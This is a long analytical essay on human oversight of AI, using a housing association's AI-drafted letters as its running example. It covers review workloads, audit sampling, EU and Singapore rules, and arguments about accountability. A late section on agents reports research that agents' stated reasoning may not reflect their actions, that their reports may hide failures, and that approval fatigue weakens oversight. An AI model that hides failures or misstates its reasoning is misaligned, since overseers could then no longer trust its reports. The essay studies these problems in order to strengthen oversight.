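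DECIDE-AI specifies what researchers should report, which is less demanding than specifying what results they should achieve, but a team usually has to find something out before it can report it. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces the checklist, whose early items cover the medical problem, current standard practice, the intended patients and users, where the system will fit into patients' care, and its intended effect. For the letters, the team would write down how officers deal with arrears now, which tenants will receive AI-drafted letters, at what point an officer sees the draft, and what should improve.

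The pilot reviewer is in the loop and approves or rejects each letter. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, recommends recording why people override a system, along with delays, failures and whether users understand what they see. Reasons are more useful than totals. A monthly total of 30 rejections shows the owner only that something is wrong, but if she knows that 25 were for amounts that ignored a recent payment, she can fix the feed from the rent accounts. The same paper recommends that teams suspend a system when its inputs are missing or its performance falls outside limits they set beforehand. For example, the association could halt the pilot if reviewers find more than a certain number of wrong amounts in a week. Some rules exempt research and pilots from certain duties, but a wrong letter causes a tenant the same problem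 whether or not the association calls the project a pilot.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that people who mostly follow the software's recommendations may be relying on it sensibly or too much. A reviewer who approves 98 per cent of letters may have an excellent tool or may have stopped reading them. To find out which, someone else has to check a sample of the letters she approved, without knowing what she decided.

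Gallifant and colleagues found the same problem in a more controlled setting. After their silent trial, they asked 17 research staff to assess 20 notes, some with the AI system's suggestions and some without. With the suggestions, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four, and the share of notes on which staff got all six current severity grades right rose from 19.4 to 25.9 per cent. The biggest change was in the staff's agreement with each other about severity, which rose from between 0.22 and 0.51 to above 0.8 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

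The researchers think the staff agreed more because they anchored on the same suggestions, though better reviewing probably explains some of the increase. People who copy from one source will agree with each other even where the source is wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't design the study to find out whether staff missed more of the system's errors. An association that runs a pilot should therefore not treat agreement among its reviewers as proof that the letters are right.

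### From 400 letters to 4,000

The reviewer's job can change completely between the pilot and deployment, even if her job description doesn't. The figures in this example are invented. During the pilot, the tool drafts 400 letters a week, of which 5 per cent are faulty, and the reviewers have 40 hours between them. The pilot goes well, so the association extends the tool to all its letters and keeps the same reviewers.

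| | Pilot | Full use |
|---|---|---|
| Letters a week | 400 | 4,000 |
| Faulty drafts (5%) | 20 | 200 |
| Review time per letter | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| Share of faults that reviewers catch | 80% | 40% |
| Faulty letters sent | 4 | 120 |

The number of letters has grown tenfold and the number of faulty letters sent has grown thirtyfold, although the tool is as accurate as before. If the reviewers still caught 80 per cent of the faults, 40 faulty letters would go out each week. The other 80 go out because the reviewers have less time. The fall to 40 per cent is an assumption, and the accuracy reviewers actually lose under time pressure would have to be measured by experiment. But nobody can open a rent account, find the right figure and compare it with a letter in 36 seconds.

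Both columns would satisfy a policy that a human approves every letter. Keeping review at six minutes per letter would take 400 hours a week, or about ten full-time staff, and the association may well have adopted the tool to avoid hiring people.

Reviewing fewer letters more carefully helps only if somebody knows where the faults are. If the reviewers pick 400 of the 4,000 letters at random and spend six minutes on each, they will see about 20 faulty letters and catch 16, so 184 will go out. That is worse than skimming everything, which lets 120 through. But suppose the pilot's records show that three quarters of the faults occur in letters about repayment plans, which make up a tenth of the total. The reviewers could then spend six minutes on each of those 400 letters and catch 120 of their 150 faults. Eighty faulty letters would still go out, 50 of them unread. This is a better result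 than skimming gives, but the owner has to be willing to say that she chose it.

Participants in workshops run by Faas and colleagues faced even tighter limits. They had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 41 answers to each of two exercises, less than 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades. Some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which may help reviewers stay alert but is a poor way to find mistakes. Participants also wanted a clearer idea of their task. The workshops were small and measured people's experiences, so they don't show which method finds the most errors.

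### Oversight in layers

When there are too many outputs for one person to approve each carefully, other people have to do part of the reviewing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for dividing this work. It separates the *task layer*, where people and an AI system do a job, from the *oversight layer*, where people monitor the job and step in. Each layer includes people, technology and an organisation with its rules and workloads.

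Their main example is a tool for detecting bleeding in head CT scans. In the task layer, the AI system highlights suspicious regions and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. Radiologists or emergency doctors interpret the scan and decide what to do, following the hospital's protocols. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses, and clinical safety officers monitor the system's performance for drift. Software helps them by recording diagnoses and flagging those that may be wrong. The hospital is responsible for giving these people time for the reviews and a way to reach each other.

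The oversight layer usually needs at least three parts.

- *Real-time oversight* corrects or halts a single output before it does harm. A radiologist changes an error in an AI-generated report about one patient.
- *Systemic oversight* looks at many cases over days or weeks and changes the system, the task or the organisation. A designer notices that performance is drifting and retrains the model.
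- *Compliance oversight* enforces the law and the organisation's contracts. A hospital's compliance officer uses reports from patients to insist on retraining.

Every overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, but their interventions differ in scope. In the head-scan example, the radiologist can override one result. The hospital's radiology governance committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients. The clinical lead can suspend it for the conditions in which it fails, and then informs the digital team and the vendor. Setting out these powers makes it much clearer who may stop what than a rule that "a human must be able to intervene".

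An officer who corrects a wrong amount in a letter before posting it does the real-time review. An analyst does the systemic review when she reads three months of corrections, finds that most concern recent payments, and gets the data feed repaired. Without her, officers could correct the same fault every day for a year, each thinking it was a one-off. The data protection officer handles compliance when a tenant complains that her letter contained somebody else's address.

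One person can have several of these roles. A radiologist both uses the head-scan tool and oversees it in real time. This is convenient, but it raises the same difficulty as the officer who checks her own draft. A system can also have too many people with overlapping jobs. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to an AI system that scores recorded job interviews, they wrote down each person's role and found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

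The framework assesses any overseer with five practical questions: is the information available to her, can she notice what matters in it, does she interpret it correctly, is she able to act (which includes having permission, skill and willingness), and is the intervention feasible in the circumstances? The reviewer with 36 seconds a letter can't notice what matters, and intervening probably isn't feasible for her either. She may have a button that stops a letter, but pressing it a few hundred times a week and giving a reason each time would take longer than her shift.

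The evidence for the framework is limited so far. Its developers filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and they report that it revealed hidden gaps. They wrote these cases themselves, and they didn't test whether organisations that use the template make fewer mistakes. The template is still useful for finding out who is supposed to do what, and it takes little effort to try.

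### What the EU and Singapore ask for

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of this oversight for *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 14 mainly requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with safeguards that match each system's risks, autonomy and context. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits, it also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

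Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell workers before using a high-risk system at work.

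An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including hiring systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Until then, organisations can use the two articles to prepare.

In the terms of Gaube and colleagues, Article 14 mostly equips the real-time overseer, and Article 26 adds some of the systemic and compliance work. The important requirements in Article 26 are authority and support. A deployer that gives a temporary worker 4,000 letters and no power to slow them down would struggle to claim that it has provided either. Neither article specifies how long a review should take or what share of faults a reviewer must catch, so an organisation could appoint a qualified person and still set her an impossible task. The duties also start with use, so an organisation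 must decide for itself how to run most of the earlier stages. A tool that only drafts rent reminders probably isn't high-risk, in which case these duties wouldn't apply to it.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit in advance which tools and data an AI agent can access, define checkpoints at which a person must approve the agent's actions, add technical controls, and prepare users for their share of the responsibility.

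The EU requires human oversight when a system's purpose is sensitive enough, while Singapore's checkpoints depend more on what an agent is about to do. The second approach suits the housing association better once it replaces its chatbot with an agent. The agent could look up accounts and draft reminders freely, but it would need approval before changing a balance or sending an eviction notice. Reviewers would then have fewer decisions to make and more time for each. This works only if the association has correctly identified which actions need approval, and an agent can still do damage through a series of small steps that never trigger a checkpoint. The EU approach at least requires the deployer to monitor the whole system.

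### Sampling afterwards

After the tool has been in use for a while, most of the people who introduced it will have moved on to other things. An auditor then reviews its work from the records. It is too late for her to fix any of the letters, but she has time to read them and no deadline that depends on her approving them.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a language model that advised clinicians in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya for three months in 2024. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and found harmful advice in 115. In 67 cases, the advice had reached the final notes even though the clinician was supposed to judge it first. They also found 118 cases in which a risk in the clinician's first notes had disappeared from the final version. The final notes don't show whether any patient was harmed. Still, the clinics' managers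 could hardly have learned either number from the clinicians, who presumably thought the notes were correct when they signed them.

An auditor who can't read everything has to decide how many letters are enough. If a proportion *p* of all letters is faulty, the chance that one randomly chosen letter is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The auditor wants this chance to be so small that a clean sample would be surprising unless the true fault rate were below *p*. If she wants confidence *c*, she needs

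*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of letters are faulty, this is ln(0.05) / ln(0.99), or 298.1, so she has to read 299 letters and find no fault in any of them. At six minutes a letter, that takes about 30 hours.

A small sample can easily miss a problem. In the invented example, 3 per cent of the letters sent at full volume were faulty. A manager who looks at 20 letters has a 54 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong, while an auditor who reads 299 will almost certainly find at least one faulty letter.

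The rule holds only if the auditor chooses the letters at random and recognises every fault she sees, and both conditions are easy to break. The formula doesn't apply if the team picks the letters, or if she reads only letters that led to complaints. If she catches only 80 per cent of the faults, she needs 373 clean letters to support the same claim. If she finds one fault, she needs a sample of 473 letters with no second fault to be equally confident. She should plan for that possibility before she starts, instead of adding letters until the result supports the claim.

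A threshold of 1 per cent may suit appointment reminders. For eviction notices, the association might want to be sure that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong, which would require the auditor to read 2,995 without finding a fault. If it sends only a few hundred such notices a year, no sample can provide that assurance, so a person with enough time should check every one.

The 299 letters also have to come from the same version of the tool. When the supplier replaces the model or a new officer rewrites the prompt, last month's clean sample is from a system the association no longer uses. The auditor has to start counting again, and perhaps the association should put the new version through a short silent trial first.

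## The case for experimenting first and adding rules later

People who want to experiment first would count the housing officer's unapproved letter as a discovery, because she found a use for a chatbot that no manager had thought of. If she had needed permission to try it, she would probably have written the letter herself and told nobody about the idea. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, makes this argument about employers and their staff. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a US think tank, makes a broader argument about governments and inventors.

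### What workers find, and why they hide it

In *Detecting the Secret Cyborgs*, a June 2023 post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, Mollick argues that people who get a general-purpose tool work out how to make their own jobs easier with it. Researchers have seen plumbers, librarians and surgeons do this. Head office can't do it for them. Consultants don't know how AI would help a particular company, and the strategy councils that can write policy don't do the work. An experienced housing officer can quickly see whether an AI draft would upset a tenant, so she learns what the tool is good for by trying it.

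She may then keep quiet about it, which makes her one of Mollick's "secret cyborgs", because her employer has banned chatbots or because her colleagues may think less of her letters once they know how she writes them. If her employer finds out that she has automated most of her job, it may dismiss some of her colleagues or give everyone more tenants. Mollick's evidence in 2023 was thin, consisting of conversations with people who were dodging bans and a Twitter poll that he called unscientific. *Making AI Work*, his 2025 post, gives more evidence. Companies that offer an official chatbot usually find that only about 20 per cent of staff use it, while over 40 per cent of American workers say they use AI at work. These figures describe different groups, so the gap between them doesn't measure how many people are hiding their use, but it is what he would expect if many were.

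If Mollick is right, a strict rule meant to make someone accountable for AI can leave an organisation knowing less about how its staff use AI. His remedy involves three groups.

- *Leadership* describes what work will look like with AI, reassures staff that sharing a discovery won't lead to layoffs, and marks out areas in which they may try anything. It also pays for discoveries. In 2023 he suggested prizes as large as a year's salary.
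- *The Crowd* is the whole workforce, who try things in their own jobs and share what works.
- *The Lab* is a small team, drawn partly from the keenest users, that works mainly on AI. It turns the Crowd's prompts into simple tools, releases them and measures the results. It also writes its own tests, because public benchmarks can't show whether a model is any good at, say, letters about rent arrears. Some of what it builds will fail, and it tries again when a better model comes out.

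At the housing association, the Lab might take the officer's prompt, try it on 50 old cases and give every officer an improved version. This resembles an approved test, but it starts from something a worker has already found useful.

Neither post settles who would be accountable to the tenant. Mollick asked in 2023 how companies should control work that might contain invented facts, and conceded there were no easy answers. His prizes could make the problem worse, since an officer hoping to win a year's salary for a time-saving prompt has little reason to mention the letters that came out wrong. The association could also offer rewards for reporting failures.

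### Innocent until proven guilty

Thierer describes two attitudes to new technology in his book *Permissionless Innovation*, from the Mercatus Center. Under the *precautionary principle*, as he defines it, society restricts or forbids an invention until its developers can prove that it won't cause any harm. Under *permissionless innovation*, people may experiment by default, and society deals with problems if they appear. He makes an exception where someone has a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm, and gives new drugs as an example in an interview with Jared Meyer. In a later book, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), he writes that innovators should generally be "considered innocent until proven guilty".

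The case for experimenting first is a claim about who bears the burden of proof. Thierer doesn't want to abolish regulation, and in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) he observes that other defenders of permissionless innovation rarely do either. They mostly want "breathing room". In *Bucking the 'mother, may I?' mentality*, he also argues that people need to make some mistakes, because wisdom and resilience come from experience, including occasional failure.

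His argument is weaker against requiring a named owner before a trial than against a ban. That requirement isn't precautionary in his sense, because nobody has to prove that the trial is harmless.

It also needs adjusting before it applies inside an organisation. An entrepreneur who tries out an idea risks at least some of her own money, while the housing officer uses her employer's name and a tenant's personal details. In *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"*, Manne (2014) complained that people were using the phrase to excuse innovators from private agreements. He then corrected himself, having learned that Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, coined it with private obstacles in mind. So the phrase's history doesn't settle whether an employee should need her manager's permission.

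A criminal court can presume innocence because someone else is gathering evidence. Presuming that a practice is harmless is likewise reasonable only if someone could find out about any harm. If an officer drafts letters on a personal account and keeps no copies, nobody can make a compelling case against the practice, however many letters are wrong.

### What approval costs

Applicants usually have to state on an approval form what the tool is for. That is a sensible thing to ask about a rent-accounting package, but it is hard to answer for a chatbot. Officers might use it to translate letters, summarise a three-year dispute about damp, or rehearse an awkward phone call, and they won't know which of these works until they have tried. Collingridge's point that nobody can foresee the effects of a new technology applies to its benefits as well as its harms.

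Approval also costs the same for harmless trials as for harmful ones. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each approval takes £300 of staff time, that 2 per cent of proposed trials would do harm, and that the committee recognises half of those. The association then pays

£300 / (0.02 × 0.5) = £30,000

for every harmful trial it prevents. That is poor value if the harm is a clumsy appointment letter, and cheap if it is a wrongful eviction. The sum also leaves out the good ideas that staff never propose because they can't face the form.

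The result changes if the officer only has to write down who owns the trial, which data she may use and when it ends. If this takes £10 of her time and averts only one harmful trial in ten, the cost is £10 / (0.02 × 0.1), or £5,000 for each harmful trial averted. The cost of approval is therefore a good reason to sort trials by how much damage they could do and to ask very little of most of them. Recording an owner and an end date takes so little time that cost is a weak objection to it.

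The remaining objection to early rules is that lawmakers write them for problems they have imagined. For example, EU lawmakers adopted the AI Act in 2024 and had to amend it two years later. In the recitals to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus, they acknowledge a compliance burden "heavier than expected". They postponed the duties for high-risk systems and relaxed the duty to make sure that staff understand AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but needn't guarantee any particular level.

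The second change supports the experimenters' case more than the first does. Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the delay doesn't show that the risks were imaginary. A third change supports both sides. The 2024 Act had no specific ban on AI systems that produce fake intimate images of real people. Lawmakers added one, which applies from December 2026, after such systems had come into widespread use. The new rule addresses a harm that has already happened, as Mollick and Thierer would want, but the people in the images, many of them women, were harmed before the ban existed.

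### Where the law leaves room for trials

Lawmakers in Europe and officials in the United States already accept part of this view. Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8), reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The Digital Omnibus amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but not these two.

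The exclusions are narrower than they sound. Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so a developer who tests an unreleased tool on invented tenants is outside the Act, but may come under it when she tests the tool on real ones. The exclusion also doesn't cover the housing officer, because her chatbot is already on the market. The Act probably imposes few obligations on her for drafting rent reminders anyway, but EU data protection law would apply as soon as she typed in a tenant's arrears, even if she called it a trial.

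The Act provides two supervised ways to test high-risk systems. In a *regulatory sandbox* (Articles 57 to 59), a developer tests a system in a controlled setting under an authority's guidance. The authority won't fine her for breaking the Act if she follows the agreed plan and the guidance in good faith, but she remains liable for any damage to other people. Articles 60 and 61 let developers test certain high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains that lawmakers included this option because sandboxes can be very complex for developers.

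US federal agencies have looser rules. In April 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, known as M-25-21. It requires agencies to take precautions with *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For example, agencies must test such a system before deployment and assess its likely impact. If they don't take the required precautions, they must stop using the system. Pilots are exempt from these precautions under certain conditions.

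| | EU sandbox | EU real-world test outside a sandbox | US agency pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lets it start | A public authority, which agrees a plan with the developer | A public authority, which approves the test plan | The agency's own chief AI officer, who certifies it |
| Time limit | Set in the plan | Six months, with one extension of up to six more (2024 text) | "Limited scale and duration", with no maximum |
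| People affected | Can claim compensation for damage under ordinary liability law | Must normally give informed consent | Can opt in or out "when possible" |
| Other precautions | The authority supervises | Qualified people oversee the test | The usual precautions "where practicable" |

Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up a sandbox, instead of August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note. A company that wants to experiment under supervision may therefore have to wait. The EU's AI Office may also open its own sandbox and must give smaller companies priority, according to the European Parliament's summary of the changes. The new *Article 60a* extends real-world testing to products that EU safety law regulates separately, a group that now includes machinery, if a member state allows the tests.

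M-25-21 was still in force in August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for federal agencies, applied the memorandum's high-impact standard to recruitment. Vought wrote the memorandum to speed up the use of AI, and he complains in it of "bureaucratic bottlenecks". But he requires pilots to be limited in some way, and a particular official must certify each one before it starts. He also wants accountable officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risks of each use.

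### Pilots that don't end

The main objection to the US exemption is that it covers pilots that affect real people. The right to opt out could protect someone claiming benefits, for example, but it applies only "when possible", and they may not know enough about the system to opt out.

Another worry is that a pilot may never end. An agency that calls its project a pilot can skip an impact assessment it would otherwise have to write, so it has a reason to keep the label. M-25-21 is stricter about waivers, which let an agency drop particular precautions for a system already in use. The chief AI officer must justify each waiver in writing, confirm every year that it is still valid, and report it to OMB. The pilot clause requires none of this after the first certification.

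OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to list their AI uses at every stage, including pilots and uses they haven't deployed yet. The 2025 inventory has about 3,600 entries. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that most were still in pre-deployment or pilot phases. Agencies had retired about 9 per cent. These totals show how much federal AI use could fall under an exemption without an end date. They don't prove that pilots go on too long, because many of the projects may be new and NASA's large increase came from a change in reporting.

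An end date is easy to add. The EU's six-month limit, with one possible extension, still gives a developer room to experiment, and if she needs longer, she has to explain why.

### Light rules that grow

Experimenters can reasonably reply that light rules don't stay light. A three-line form gains a fourth line after the first mistake, then a legal review, then a committee. Mollick says that the general counsel's office is often the "choke point" for AI in the companies he talks to, and that many firms still ban it for outdated privacy reasons. When the White House (2025) announced M-25-21, Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" and old procurement processes for the slow adoption of AI. Neither offers figures, and Barbaccia was promoting a policy.

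The best example comes from M-25-21 itself. Its precautions apply only to high-impact AI, but in August 2026 OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, complained that "overly cautious" agencies too often treated any use of AI in hiring as high-impact (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). Officials had applied the precautions to uses they were never meant to cover, presumably because officials don't get into trouble for doing unnecessary paperwork. Under OPM's solution, an official who decides that a use isn't high-impact must still document this for the chief AI officer (MeriTalk, *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*).

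Caution may have been right in some of these cases. OPM reasons that AI isn't the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence and reaches her own conclusion. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, replies that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without making the decision. The European Commission's draft guidelines are closer to his view. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that under the guidelines, having a human in the process doesn't by itself stop a system from being high-risk.

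Approval can also slow down as requests increase, even if no rules are added. Suppose requests reach a committee at random, at an average rate of λ a month, and it handles them one at a time, at an average rate of μ a month, with some taking longer than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time from request to decision is 1 / (μ − λ) months. A committee that can handle ten requests a month and receives five will answer in about six days on average. If it receives nine, the average is a month, and at nine and a half it is two months. Staff who have to wait two months for permission to try a free chatbot will be tempted to use it on their own phones without approval.

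Trials queue up only if people have to wait for an answer. An officer who only has to tell her team head what she is trying can start right away. This is a good reason to require just notice for most trials, and to keep approval for the few that could do serious damage.

### What both sides accept

Both sides accept some limits on experiments. Mollick wants leaders to permit AI where it is ethically and legally possible, which implies forbidding it elsewhere. Thierer allows restrictions where the case for serious harm is compelling. People who want a named owner first can accept that early rules should be few, that staff learn things from using a tool that no committee knows, and that rules should change as evidence comes in. Neither side has much reason to require an officer to get permission before trying a chatbot on an invented tenant, or to let an untested AI agent send eviction notices.

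They disagree about the cases in between, such as the first letter to a real tenant. Mollick would want the officer to show it to her colleagues. Someone on the other side would want a person to know about it and be able to stop the next one. The housing association could satisfy both with a standing rule that anyone may try a chatbot on letters with the names and addresses removed, as long as they check every figure against the rent account, tell their team head within a week, and stop after two months unless the team head agrees to continue. The team head is responsible for the trial once he hears of it. But officers will tell him only if they believe that they won't lose the tool and that no colleague will lose her job.

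## The case that human review cannot carry the accountability

The standing rule for trying out a chatbot works only if officers check every figure against the rent account. People who hold the third view doubt that officers can keep this up for long, and think it unfair to blame them when they can't. This doubt is much older than chatbots, and its best-known statement is about industrial plants and cockpits.

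### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to plant operators once a computer takes over most of their work. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the rest, including watching the computer and taking over when it fails. Something unusual is probably happening by then, so the operators need more skill than before, but they have had less practice. They may overcorrect, making the process swing around its target, and they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own control is clumsy.

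The human reviewer also lacks information. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, which the next generation wouldn't have. Similarly, an officer who has only ever edited drafts may not notice when one is likely to frighten a tenant, while a colleague who has written arrears letters for ten years will.

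Even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour when watching a display where almost nothing happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, checking those decisions is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" for her. At most, she can judge whether they look acceptable.

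That last argument applies poorly to rent letters, because the association uses the chatbot for its speed and any officer can compare two figures. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. Her case against relying on a reviewer is therefore strong when the reviewer has 36 seconds for each letter, but much weaker when the reviewer has six minutes. Instead of removing people, she suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator. She added that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. The association could ask each officer to write a few letters a week without the chatbot.

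### Blame for the nearest person

Bainbridge was mainly concerned with whether operators can do the job. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, asked what happens to them when they fail. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation.

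Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. But managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money.

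Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that they took the blame for decisions made by the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it. Two famous accidents (the other is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009) show how easily this can happen, though not how often. It happens easily because the last person to touch the controls (at the housing association, whoever pressed send) is the easiest to find.

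Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed review arrangement also creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

### What 41 policies assume

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021; final version published in a law journal in 2022), Green tested this worry against 41 documents he had collected, including laws, bills, official guidance and court rulings, that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The documents take three approaches.

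| What the document asks for | Number | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decision, or only some, may be "solely" automated | 20 | An official who approves everything is enough to comply |
| A person must have discretion to overrule the algorithm | 14 | People often overrule it when it is right and follow it when it is wrong |
| Human involvement must be "meaningful" | 7 | No document defines this, and explanations and training don't reliably help |

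Green concludes from the research that people can't reliably do what these policies require, although he mentions an exception in Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. One cause of the failures is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Green then argues that policies requiring human review are themselves harmful because they make a faulty algorithm look safe to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about its accuracy but let judges consult it in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in question because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this reasoning circular. Judges have no reason to look at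 a score that can't change any sentence, and if it can change one, telling them to use discretion doesn't make it more accurate.

The policies also shift blame onto lower-ranking staff. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks the detective could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

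This second argument doesn't depend on the first. Even if reviewers caught every error, an agency could still point to their review to avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all. Better reviewers might even make that question harder to raise.

### Evidence before adoption

Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for a high-stakes decision must first justify it in writing. He would forbid some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, the agency considers how much human discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm, given the stakes. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is well tested, the algorithm can decide more or less alone. If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide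 without it. In the remaining cases, people should decide, and the agency may add the algorithm only if it can show that doing so improves their decisions.

The agency has to show by experiment that people can perform the oversight expected of them. Members of the public try out the algorithm in a laboratory, which is quick and does no harm, and then the officials who would use it do the same. If these tests suggest that people can do the job, the agency must still publish its case and get approval from the public or an elected body before adopting the algorithm. After adoption, it continues to monitor how well people perform the oversight. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the city council has approved it.

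Thierer would presume that an invention is harmless until proven otherwise, whereas Green presumes that human oversight doesn't work until the agency proves that it does. The difference is smaller than it looks, because Green's laboratory tests are also experiments, though they don't involve real tenants or defendants.

The full procedure would be far too burdensome for rent reminders, and Green intends it only for decisions above some threshold of importance. But the association could run a simple version of the central test. It could plant ten errors among 50 old drafts, give two officers as much time per letter as they would have in practice, and count the errors they find. If they find only four, the board will know before the pilot starts that it needs some other safeguard.

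### Agents and the people who supervise them

The algorithms in Green's survey mostly give an official one score to accept or reject. An AI agent gives her much more to check. Suppose a housing officer asks an agent to sort out a tenant's arrears. It reads the tenant's emails, looks up her payments, drafts a repayment plan, changes the balance and writes the letter. The officer now has to supervise five steps, and the agent stops to ask for her permission along the way. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as *approval fatigue*, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

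Reading more carefully wouldn't solve this. An agent can produce plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them. Its stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, and its report may hide a failure. Sometimes an overseer can't find out in practice why the agent chose one tool over another.

Mitchell and colleagues add Bainbridge's point about practice. An officer who lets the agent handle arrears for a year loses some of the judgement she needs to check it, or, in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". They also raise the possibility of a feedback loop. If a developer treats users' approvals as a sign of success when training the next model, tired users will reward plans that are easy to skim, and the next model may produce more of them.

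One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent acts and the user has to keep track of its plan as it unfolds. That makes the task harder, but people might still learn to do it. Their more worrying reply is that agents are changing so fast that by the time users have learned where one fails, they may be supervising a different one.

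Some of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are for developers. Developers could make users record their own decision before they see the agent's, and ask them at important moments what assumption an approval rests on. They could also limit what the agent may do without permission and present related changes together, so that the officer sees the whole repayment plan at once instead of clicking through each step.

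Deployers could have staff regularly do the work without AI, enforce breaks, and rotate people between tasks. They could choose reviewers who gain nothing from an approval, and stop rewarding them for volume. They could also plant known errors, called *canaries*, and give a rest, a different task or more training to reviewers who miss them.

Some of these remedies have drawbacks. Recording how long each reviewer spends on a letter is surveillance, and a manager may later use the figures to judge her performance. A reviewer who knows this can leave each letter open for six minutes while she reads something else. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Mitchell and colleagues assembled their list largely from research on other kinds of automation, so whether the whole package works for agents is still unknown.

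### When oversight can work

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that critics risk discarding something valuable if they dismiss human oversight before it is clear what would make it effective. They propose that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions, each to a degree that suits the context. Faas and colleagues later adopted these four conditions.

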